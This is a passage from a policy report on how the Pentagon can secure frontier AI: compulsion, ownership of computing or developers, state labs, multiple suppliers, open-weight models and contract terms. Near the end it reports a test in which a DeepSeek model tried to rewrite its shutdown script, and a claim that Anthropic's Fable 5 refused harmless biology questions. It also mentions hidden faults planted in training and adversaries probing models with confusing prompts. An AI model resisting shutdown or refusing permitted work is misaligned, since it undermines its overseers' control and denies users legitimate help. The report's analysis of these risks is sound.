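These powers also do little about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The August framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary scheme for American developers would not bind Chinese ones anyway.

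### Does compulsion drive suppliers away?

Many critics of the February threat worried about its effect on other companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that punishing Anthropic would show other firms how far the government would go to change their products. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that the dispute could undermine the Pentagon's own adoption of AI. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim feared that it would also destroy bipartisan support for the Defense Production Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

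The main reply is that developers stay because of the wider market. They want American customers, investors and computing power, and turning down military work does not free them from American law. The government can apply the Defense Production Act to a company that has never sold anything to the Pentagon, and the June export order affected Anthropic's commercial models months after its military business had collapsed. A developer that expects compulsion may therefore prefer to stay on good terms with the government. Vincent lists eight companies that agreed in May to put their technology on classified networks, adding Oracle to the seven named in other reports.

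Those agreements came after the February threat but before the June export order, so they cannot show how suppliers reacted to the order. Some effects would also take longer to appear. A developer might give the government less information about its next model, or put its best engineers on products that officials are unlikely to restrict. Large developers can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, but a small company might avoid military work altogether. So far, compulsion seems to have driven away few willing suppliers, but the companies that signed had mostly accepted the Pentagon's terms already, and nobody had compelled them.

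## State ownership of computing, shares and models

The US government can take a commercial AI model off the market, but no law clearly lets it order a developer to build the model it wants. A state can also seek influence through ownership, by buying the computers that run AI, buying shares in a developer, taking over a whole company, or building its own model. The costs range from nothing to more than a trillion dollars, and spending more does not always give the state more control over what a model can do.

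### The Pentagon's plan for its own computing

Sovereign AI means AI computing or models that a state can run without another party's permission. The $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" in 2027 is for computing. Different parts of the military currently buy their own clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, as the need arises. The Department of War considers this wasteful and wants a shared system with several parts:

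- data centres and other central infrastructure that the government owns
- some computing that contractors own and operate for the military
- regional centres in the United States and abroad, which would support the training of models and the work of the combatant commands
- portable units in containers, for use in the field

"Sovereign" does not mean the government would own everything. A contractor that owns a data centre can raise its price when the contract ends, as a model developer can.

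The government-owned part is probably the largest. In May 2026 officials described a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" plan, which appears to be part of the same request. The Pentagon would build several hardened data centres at once, all secure enough for its most sensitive intelligence, and fill them with GPUs and supercomputers. An official told DefenseScoop that government ownership would "maximize federal buying power" and that the computers would also support AI elsewhere in government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

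### What Congress did with the request

The Pentagon asked for the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. That sum includes a $4.2 billion line for buying equipment, which received nothing in the two previous years or in the regular 2027 budget, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

The reconciliation bill never got far. In June Senator Mitch McConnell, who heads the Senate's subcommittee on defence spending, said it was "safe to conclude" there would not be another reconciliation bill (Breaking Defense). By July House Republicans were working on a plan with only $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). The Pentagon wanted more than that for drones and AI alone. *Republicans lost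 hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported on 19 November that many Republicans did not want to spend their final days in power adding to the national debt. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

Senators tried to save part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for the F-35. Most or all of this money seems to come from the $69 billion, which would leave about $13 billion for everything else, including drones. Even if all of that remainder went to AI computing, it would cover less than a third of the AI computing request.

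The committee also objects to one-time money in principle. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. The objection seems particularly strong for data centres, which need electricity and staff every year and new chips every few years. Some House members have a different worry, and in June their appropriations committee added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

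Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the White House's emergency budget request of June 2026 included $67.1 billion for defence but no dedicated money for AI software. The military mostly buys such software from the accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran has drained. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the armed forces, so he has a financial interest in such funding. But the basic problem is real, because without money for software the Pentagon could end up with expensive data centres and too little to run in them.

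### The case for commercial data centres

Joshua Marcuse of Google Public Sector makes the opposing case in an essay for CNAS. He argues that military demand for AI will far exceed even optimistic forecasts of what government data centres could supply, and that if the Pentagon built its own, it would compete with American companies for chips, electricity and building space. Commercial data centres would let it share equipment the private market is already paying for, he says, and an enemy would find it harder to knock out many commercial sites than a few government ones.

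Marcuse accepts that someone still has to develop secure ways of doing this. He is probably right about supply, since private companies are building far more computing than the Pentagon asked for, without waiting for Congress. His argument is weaker for work that has to continue during a dispute with a supplier. A cloud company that owns the servers can change its terms or withdraw, whereas nobody outside the government can switch off a machine in a government building. A ministry could sensibly use commercial data centres for office work and keep its own for targeting and intelligence.

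### Why owning computers does not provide a frontier model

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bomb, has owned some of the world's fastest computers. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. The laboratory had the computer, thousands of scientists and the ability to work in secret, but it still needed a commercial developer to supply the model.

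To turn computing into a frontier model, a developer needs training data, software and many experiments, most of which never leave the company. Its researchers know which methods failed, and a government cannot buy that knowledge along with the chips. Scale is also a problem, because the $46 billion request is about two-thirds of what Anthropic has to pay under its commitments in a single year, and the Pentagon would have to divide its computers between many users.

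A ministry that owns computing hardware can use it to run a model licensed from a developer or an open-weight model it has downloaded. This makes it harder for a supplier to cut off a model already in use, but the ministry still depends on the developer for the next version.

### Shares in Intel and MP Materials

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It funded the purchase with $5.7 billion of grants it had already awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

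The share purchase gave the government very little control over Intel. It has no seat on the company's board, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the profits from it, so in that respect Intel had fewer obligations to the state than before.

The agreement also includes a five-year warrant that lets the government buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the factories, which the government wants to keep under American ownership, but it does not influence which chips Intel designs.

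The Pentagon made a different kind of deal with MP Materials, which runs the only large rare earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in magnets for missiles, aircraft and electric motors. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock that it can convert into ordinary shares at $30.03 each, and received a ten-year warrant to buy more at the same price. Together these represented about 15% of the company. That made the Pentagon the largest shareholder, although the other shareholders together could easily outvote it.

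The Pentagon's influence over MP Materials comes mainly from its price and purchase guarantees. It guaranteed a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product for ten years, well above the market price at the time. MP Materials agreed to build a new magnet factory, and the Pentagon promised that customers would buy everything the factory made in its first ten years. These promises persuaded the company to make an investment it would otherwise have thought too risky. The Pentagon could have made the same promises without owning any shares, though the shares let taxpayers benefit if the company does well.

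Neither deal would work as well with a frontier AI developer. Anthropic is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it first sells shares to the public. At that price, the $8.9 billion that bought 9.9% of Intel would buy about 0.6% of Anthropic. A 9.9% stake would cost about $139 billion, three times the Pentagon's request for AI computing. Intel and MP Materials also needed the money or a guaranteed customer, while the leading AI developers already have plenty of money and customers.

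### A veto without a majority

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. Britain used golden shares when it privatised state companies in the 1980s. It still has one in BAE Systems to protect the company's limits on foreign ownership.

The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The government paid nothing for the share, which lets the president or someone he appoints block the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transferring production abroad or cutting its promised investments, among other things. The government can also choose one director. Nippon Steel accepted these terms because it needed the president's approval for the purchase.

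In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the administration reportedly threatened to veto it using the golden share. The government can use such a veto to keep a factory open, but not to make the company develop better steel.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale to a foreign owner or a transfer of model weights abroad. It might also let the government stop the company from withdrawing a model from the armed forces, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic would do. The terms would have to cover withdrawal in advance, and the developer would have to accept them. U.S. Steel's buyer had a reason to accept a golden share because it needed government approval. An AI developer might agree to one in return for an export licence, a large loan or permission to complete a merger,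 but otherwise it has little reason to.

### The National Security Investment Fund

The Pentagon wants a permanent way to make investments of this kind. It asked for $1 billion in 2027 to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would then finance itself by selling government assets and reinvesting its returns. The Pentagon presents the fund as a way to carry out President Trump's plan for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. The new fund's possible investments include critical minerals, energy, advanced manufacturing, AI hardware and quantum computing.

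The fund's entire initial $1 billion would buy less than 0.1% of Anthropic at the target valuation. The fund could have more influence over a small company that makes a scarce component or builds military software. The Pentagon also requested $20 billion to support its Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend up to $200 billion. A lender can attach conditions to a loan, but a developer with other funding can refuse it. Both requests are part of the same $350 billion package as the AI data centres, so their prospects are similarly poor.

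### Could the government take over Anthropic?

A state that wants full control of a company can try to buy it even if its owners object. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, including shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the unusual way Anthropic divides its shares might make seizing the company much cheaper than its size suggests.

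One argument for taking a majority stake rather than a whole company uses an imaginary company with 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. The government could take all the shares for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and control the company just as firmly, since a majority can replace the board. The remaining shareholders might sue, especially if the government ruined the business, but they would have a weaker case if it kept the company running much as before.

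Many technology companies separate voting power from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes. Anthropic goes further with two special shares that, according to Porcaro's account of its prospectus, have no claim on the company's economic value. One belongs to a trust that can appoint a majority of the board, and the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes, belongs to a company controlled by the founders.

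The table applies his argument to the $1.4 trillion valuation. It assumes that the ordinary shares are together worth the full amount, with the remaining 49.9% of votes spread equally among them.

| What the government takes | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51% of the ordinary shares | $714 billion | About 25% of the votes |
| All the ordinary shares | $1.4 trillion | 49.9% of the votes, and no majority on the board |
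| The two special shares | Unknown | 50.1% of the votes and the power to choose the whole board |

A buyer could thus spend almost as much as the Pentagon's entire 2027 budget request and still not control Anthropic. Owning the two special shares would be enough to control it. Porcaro thinks a court would put some value on those shares because they give control, but possibly far less than $1.4 trillion.

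American courts support part of this reasoning. They generally base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, and the trust's financial loss might be small because it receives no profits. The ordinary shareholders would be a bigger obstacle. Porcaro considers their claim surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against investors' interests. But investors who accepted that risk expected the trust to pursue Anthropic's mission, not a government's aims. If the takeover cut the company's value by only 10%, they would lose $140 billion and would sue to recover it.

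Porcaro suggests that the prospectus may leave out the risk of a seizure, but Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the document. His more original point is about the price, and he applies it to other AI companies controlled by a few people. At OpenAI, for instance, a nonprofit with 26% of the shares appoints the entire board.

### Problems after a takeover

The government could seize shares in a day, but it could not force the researchers to stay. OpenAI's board had formal control of the company in November 2023, but when it dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some of Anthropic's researchers would probably stay out of patriotism or interest in the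 work, particularly during a war. But many of them joined a company founded on independence and caution about military AI, so a large number would probably leave.

The state would still have the existing model's weights and the code that runs it, which could be valuable in an emergency. But if the researchers who would train the next model left, rivals' models would soon overtake it.

The government would also take on Anthropic's enormous bills, which the company now pays partly with revenue from customers. In the third quarter of 2026, that revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. If the company lost a fifth of it because foreign companies and cautious banks did not want to send their data to the US government, it would lose about $14 billion a year. Congress would have to replace the money or accept less research. Private investors would hesitate to invest more after seeing what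 happened to the previous investors.

A president who tried to take over an AI company would first face legal obstacles. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act has also lapsed, so a president who seized an AI company without a new law would start from a weak legal position, even if he offered a fair price. A judge might suspend the takeover within days, and staff might consider other jobs in the meantime.

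Porcaro acknowledges most of these problems and does not expect a seizure soon. He imagines it happening in an emergency, such as a company coming close to building a technology it could not control. The government might then mainly want to stop the work, so losing staff would matter much less. Compulsory purchase looks more practical for shutting down a dangerous project than for obtaining better military AI.

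### Could a state build its own frontier model?

The United States built its nuclear weapons in laboratories that the government owns and contractors operate. The government provides the land, buildings and equipment, and sets the mission. A university or company employs the staff and runs the laboratory for a fee. This arrangement lets the state keep the results while using private management and paying more than civil service salaries.

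The US government can also change the laboratory's operator without moving the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006. A group of organisations that included the university then took over, and another group replaced it in 2018. The Pentagon cannot change the F-35's contractor in a comparable way.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed around 130,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the US Army took charge. It cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The Pentagon's request for AI computing was larger than that, so a rich state could probably afford to start a project of similar size.

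A state would find it harder to sustain a frontier developer, because it would have to pay for computing every year. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, so a state that only trained models for its own use could spend less. But it would have no commercial income, and it would have to keep spending to avoid falling behind.

The Manhattan Project also had no private competitor for its physicists. A state AI laboratory would have to recruit people who can earn far more at an AI company, where some researchers have reportedly received offers worth over $100 million. New staff would need security clearances, and the laboratory would need buildings and power. If this took three years, the laboratory would have to match the commercial models available by then. The Pentagon's microchip programme of the 1980s had the same difficulty keeping up with commercial products, although microchips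 advanced more slowly than AI does now.

In a more modest example, two public Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model, in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using about 4,000 advanced chips. Apertus shows that a small country can make a competent model with public money and know exactly what went into it. It was well behind the best commercial models at release, but its makers had not set out to beat them.

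A government could instead hire a frontier developer to run a state laboratory. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran a plutonium plant in Washington State for the US government, which paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI developer could bring its methods and some of its staff, and the state would own the resulting weights. But the developer would be giving a customer the knowledge that its commercial business depends on, so it would probably want a much larger fee than DuPont's, or strict limits on what the state could do with the model.

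### Arguments for and against a national AI project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Its main reason was competition with China. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad powers to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission did not recommend a state laboratory, and these contracts would leave most of the work in private hands.

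Sitaraman and Pascal argue more directly for public ownership in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They argue that a government which relies on a few powerful companies for AI exposes itself to high prices, lock-in and conflicts of interest. With its own models and experts, it would have an alternative and could better judge what companies sell. Even a model somewhat behind the frontier could strengthen the government's bargaining position, provided it was good enough for the job.

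In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a national project. They expect China would see a huge state programme as an attempt to dominate it, and would respond with espionage or sabotage. A large data centre in a remote desert would be easy to find and attack. Private developers' data centres have the same weakness, but a rival state may find a government's open bid for supremacy more threatening.

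State ownership could also concentrate power dangerously at home. In 2024 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, concluded that centralising Western efforts to build general AI in one project would probably do more harm than good, largely because a few people could gain too much power. The risk is greatest if the state closes or absorbs its private competitors. A public laboratory operating alongside them would concentrate power much less, but would have to compete for staff and chips.

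The US government has so far chosen a narrower approach. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. The laboratories' unusual data and expert scientists give them an advantage in this work that they would not have in making a general-purpose chatbot.

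### Access, direction and veto

The table shows what each kind of ownership would give a defence ministry. "Access" means the ministry can keep using a model, and "direction" means it can decide which abilities the developers improve.

| What the state owns | Access | Direction | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Yes, if it also has a licence or an open-weight model | Only if it has its own researchers | No |
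| A minority of shares | No guarantee | Very little | Only if the agreement adds one |
| A golden share | Only if its terms stop the company from withdrawing | No | Yes, over the decisions it lists |
| The whole company, or its controlling shares | Yes, to existing models | Yes, as long as enough staff and money remain | Yes |
| A state laboratory and its models | Yes, but probably to weaker general-purpose models | Yes | Only over its own work |

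Only a takeover or a state laboratory gives a government real control over how models are developed, and both depend on researchers who can work elsewhere. If a ministry mainly fears losing access to a model during a war, its own computing and a binding licence would cost far less than buying the developer. A state laboratory makes most sense for tasks that commercial customers do not pay for, such as interpreting sonar recordings. The state already has the data for these tasks, and the laboratory could be useful without keeping up with the whole commercial frontier.

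## Keeping access without owning the supplier

A defence ministry that has little say in how frontier models develop can still prepare for losing access to the model it uses. The table lists the main risks and the remedies for each.

| Risk | How it could happen | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A supplier lets a contract lapse, as Google did with Project Maven | A second supplier, an open-weight model, long notice |
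| Changed usage policy | A supplier forbids a task that the military already relies on | Contract terms, an open-weight model |
| Unwanted update | A new version refuses questions that the old one answered | Fixed versions, the ministry's own tests |
| Falling behind | A loyal supplier's model becomes much weaker than its rivals' | Several suppliers |
| Failure of the supplier | The company runs out of money | A second supplier, a copy of the weights |

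The Pentagon's move away from Claude, the best-known loss of access so far, was the Pentagon's own choice, so it could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. A ministry would not have that time if its supplier suddenly switched off a hosted service.

### The Pentagon's multi-model policy

When the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements in May 2026, Emil Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). He had approached makers of closed and open models, as well as cloud companies, to get "diversity of supply". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* promises a system that "prevents AI vendor lock".

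In September, Michael gave another reason for approving several models, which would hold even if every supplier were willing. The leading model changes so often that the Pentagon could end up tied to one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", as Vincent reports. With several approved, it can move work to whichever is currently best.

Signing an agreement does not immediately provide a working alternative. In May, some of the eight companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when their models would arrive. ChatGPT was due on GenAI.mil in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but it arrived about eight weeks late.

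Leaving a supplier also takes time. In *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*, Nusca (2026) writes that the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after Hegseth excluded Anthropic. Nusca attributes the delay partly to Claude's deep integration in a Palantir platform. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that the Palantir work moved months before the rest.

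The suppliers also depend on one another. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection has agreed to rent $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX and that Nvidia is one of Reflection's investors. All three companies are on the Pentagon's list of eight, and trouble at SpaceX or Nvidia could also delay Reflection's next model.

### What makes models interchangeable

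Two models are interchangeable if a ministry can replace one with the other without redoing much of its own work. Connecting a new model is usually simple, because most commercial models accept text requests through similar interfaces.

Prompts, the written instructions given to a model, are harder to move from one model to another. Suppose a logistics office uses a prompt that makes one model list spare parts in a fixed format, and another program reads the list and orders the parts. A second model may list the same parts but add a sentence of explanation at the top, which makes the ordering program fail. The ministry needs tests built from its own tasks to find such faults before it switches, and it can reuse those tests on every later model.

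When a ministry changes models, security approval and integration with military software usually take longer than rewriting prompts. Staff habits may be the hardest obstacle to notice. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warns that operators and procurement teams can gradually adapt their expectations to the strengths and limits of the dominant model. If analysts stop asking for things their model refuses to do, the ministry may not realise that a rival model could do them.

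### One excellent model or two good ones?

A simple calculation shows when a ministry should accept weaker models in return for a more reliable supply. All the numbers are illustrative. The best model scores 100 for usefulness and two interchangeable rivals score 90 each. Every supplier has a 10% chance per year of leaving without notice, independently of the others. Finding a replacement takes seven months, about as long as the move away from Claude. The expected score for a year is

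S = U − p × (7/12) × 100k

where

- U is the usefulness of the models in normal service
- p is the chance that the ministry loses every model it has
- k is the harm from a month without any model, measured in months of the best model's work

The value of p falls from 10% with one supplier to 10% × 10% = 1% with two, assuming that staff can switch between the models at once. The formula treats every year in which both suppliers leave as a seven-month outage, which overstates the risk a little because the two absences might not overlap. The last column of the table shows the best model with a weaker one on standby. U is about 99.5 in that case because the ministry occasionally has to rely on the standby for seven months.

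| | One best model | Two weaker models | Best model with a weaker standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing every model in a year | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Score if k = 1 | 94.2 | 89.4 | 98.9 |
| Score if k = 3 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 97.7 |

If the only loss from an outage is the work the model would have done (k = 1), the ministry does better on average with the single best model. Using the two weaker models is better once k exceeds about 1.9. k could easily be that high in a war, or in an office where nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

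The result also depends on the suppliers being independent. If both might refuse the same controversial order, the chance of losing both is higher than 1%. With k at 3, the two weaker models lose their advantage once that chance exceeds about 4%.

The standby arrangement scores highest in both rows, but the table doesn't account for the ministry having to pay for a second model, test each new version and make staff practise with it. A ministry with only one supplier can get much of the same benefit by preparing to switch quickly. If it could cut the replacement time to one month, the single best model would score 97.5 even with k at 3.

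### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer cannot take back, alter or switch off an open-weight model that a ministry has downloaded. Some licences restrict how the model is used, but many allow almost anything. The main drawback is that open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. It compares this gap with the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Later measurements, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, show a longer lag in some skills. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has measured the gap in hacking skills. The newest figure, reported in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro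 Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), comes from another general index, produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Skill | Date in 2026 | Gap to closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and cyber defence | July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
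| Hacking and cyber defence | October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability (Artificial Analysis index) | December | 11 to 12 points | EconoTimes |

The points in the last row are not on Epoch's scale. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, put the gap at only five points on Epoch's scale on 1 September, and notes that the gap resets with every round of releases. *How far behind are open models*, however, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that its data are imperfect, partly because the companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

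A delay of a few months matters little for summarising documents but more for cyber operations, as the agencies' continued demand for Mythos showed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### The American options

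The strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is wider for a military that will not use Chinese ones. In Epoch's May data, China's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, against 159.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8, although it was nine months old.

The choice of open models has improved since then. Reflection released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as an option for governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. Google, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab also publish open models.

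Reflection says Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced with a newer version in August. AISI found GLM-5.2 roughly equal in cyber skills to closed models that Anthropic released in November 2025 and February 2026. If Beam also matches GLM-5.2 in cyber skills, the best new American open model was 8 to 11 months behind the closed frontier when it was released. This inference is rough because Reflection ran its own tests, which may not have covered the same skills.

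### What the user has to do

The supplier keeps a hosted model running, but a ministry that uses an open model has to do this itself or pay a contractor. The work includes finding suitable computers, installing security fixes, adapting the model to military work and checking that the changes have not damaged anything.

Beam has about 500 billion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs about 500 gigabytes of memory just to hold them, which requires several data-centre chips. Smaller versions store the parameters less precisely, so they need less hardware but give somewhat worse answers.

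Reflection also published ready-made configurations for running Beam, recipes for further training, and tools for measuring how that training affects the model's abilities and safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). These save the user a great deal of engineering, but the ministry still has to decide what counts as an acceptable result.

### Who will publish the next model?

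A downloaded model keeps working but falls behind newer ones, so the ministry depends on someone continuing to publish better models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open models, but it could now keep a particularly capable one on its own servers. An American developer could adopt a similar rule.

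American open models also rely heavily on Nvidia. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a major setback because the funding he provided will probably stop. Nvidia still has a commercial reason to support open models, because if a few large developers dominated AI, they could design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. But that does not guarantee that Nvidia will keep funding open models or the start-ups that make them.

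Governments could also stop publication. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Arguments for open models in defence

Two retired US Army major generals have argued for open models in Fortune. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) objects that the Pentagon rents AI it does not control, which gives a few companies an effective veto over military uses. He wants models that the United States and its closest allies can inspect, change and deploy without anyone's permission. The government could develop them itself, work with research institutions or commission open models designed for defence.

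Dees argues that the United States should design its own AI, as it already designs its own weapons. But the Pentagon still depends on Lockheed Martin for data it needs to repair the F-35, which weakens the comparison.

In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, Marks (2026) argues that no commander would accept a communications network with a single point of failure. He adds that a closed supplier can rewrite its policies or restrict access overnight. As an example of excessive caution, he cites reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology, including basic ones about mitochondria. Marks, a former commander of the Army's intelligence centre, is an analyst for CNN. Fortune's short biographies of the two men mention no ties to AI companies, though they may not list every business interest.

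The companies involved have clearer interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which earn money from access to closed models, did not sign. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, though they do not make either side wrong.

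### Security and lost safeguards

Huang has said that open source makes AI safer and more secure, partly because users can inspect it. Independent researchers can test an open model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. But nobody can predict everything a model with 500 billion parameters will do by examining those parameters. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none fully documented its training data. A ministry would therefore struggle to rule out that someone had planted a hidden fault during training.

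An enemy can download the same model, look for prompts that confuse it and prepare attacks in advance. It can also use the model itself to carry out attacks. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The Pentagon faces this second danger whether or not it uses open models, so the danger is mainly relevant to whether companies should publish them.

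Open models can also lack safeguards that closed suppliers provide. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some military users would welcome this, since the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refused.

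Suppliers' safeguards include filters as well as refusals. ChinaTechNews reports a test by the research group Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the supplier's filters and 12% of the time with them. Downloading a model's weights does not automatically provide such filters, so a ministry that runs an open model has to build its own protection, and no outside company will be watching for illegal uses.

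### What a contract can secure

A ministry that needs a closed model can reduce some of the risks through its contract. For example, the contract can bar the supplier from replacing the model until the ministry has tested the next version. The ministry runs the same tasks on both versions, switches if the results are good enough, and keeps the right to return to the old version if problems appear later. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* cites US government purchasing guidance from 2024 and 2025 that encourages version control and rollback rights.

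The military falls behind if it keeps one version for too long, but Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days leaves little time for testing. A contract could address both problems by requiring the supplier to deliver the new version quickly and keep the old one available for several months.

A notice period should be longer than the time it takes to install a replacement. In the worked comparison, seven months' notice would prevent an outage if everything went to plan, but ChatGPT's late arrival is a reason to ask for a longer period. The seven-day reporting rule in the civilian GSA clause helps officials notice a problem but does not give them time to install a replacement.

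The contract can also require the supplier to keep the service running during a dispute. A buyer that uses an other transaction agreement has to negotiate this term, and should do so before it depends on the model.

A ministry needs different protection against a supplier's bankruptcy. Companies that buy important software sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier fails or stops supporting the product. For an AI model, the third party would need the weights, the software that runs them, and enough documentation and test results for another team to take over. The contract would have to specify exactly which events trigger the release. US bankruptcy law also lets a customer keep using licensed intellectual property if the bankrupt owner abandons the contract, but it does not require the owner to provide updates. This right is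 much more useful to a ministry that already holds the weights than to one that only buys access to a service.

Under the bargaining condition, longer notice is probably the easiest of these terms for a small customer to get, because it demands little of the developer. Keeping an old version in service is harder, because it ties up chips that could serve other customers. Escrow would probably meet the most resistance, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and each extra copy could be stolen. A model that already runs on the ministry's own servers gives similar protection without involving a third party, provided a dispute with the developer does not end the licence.

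### The decision-sovereignty design

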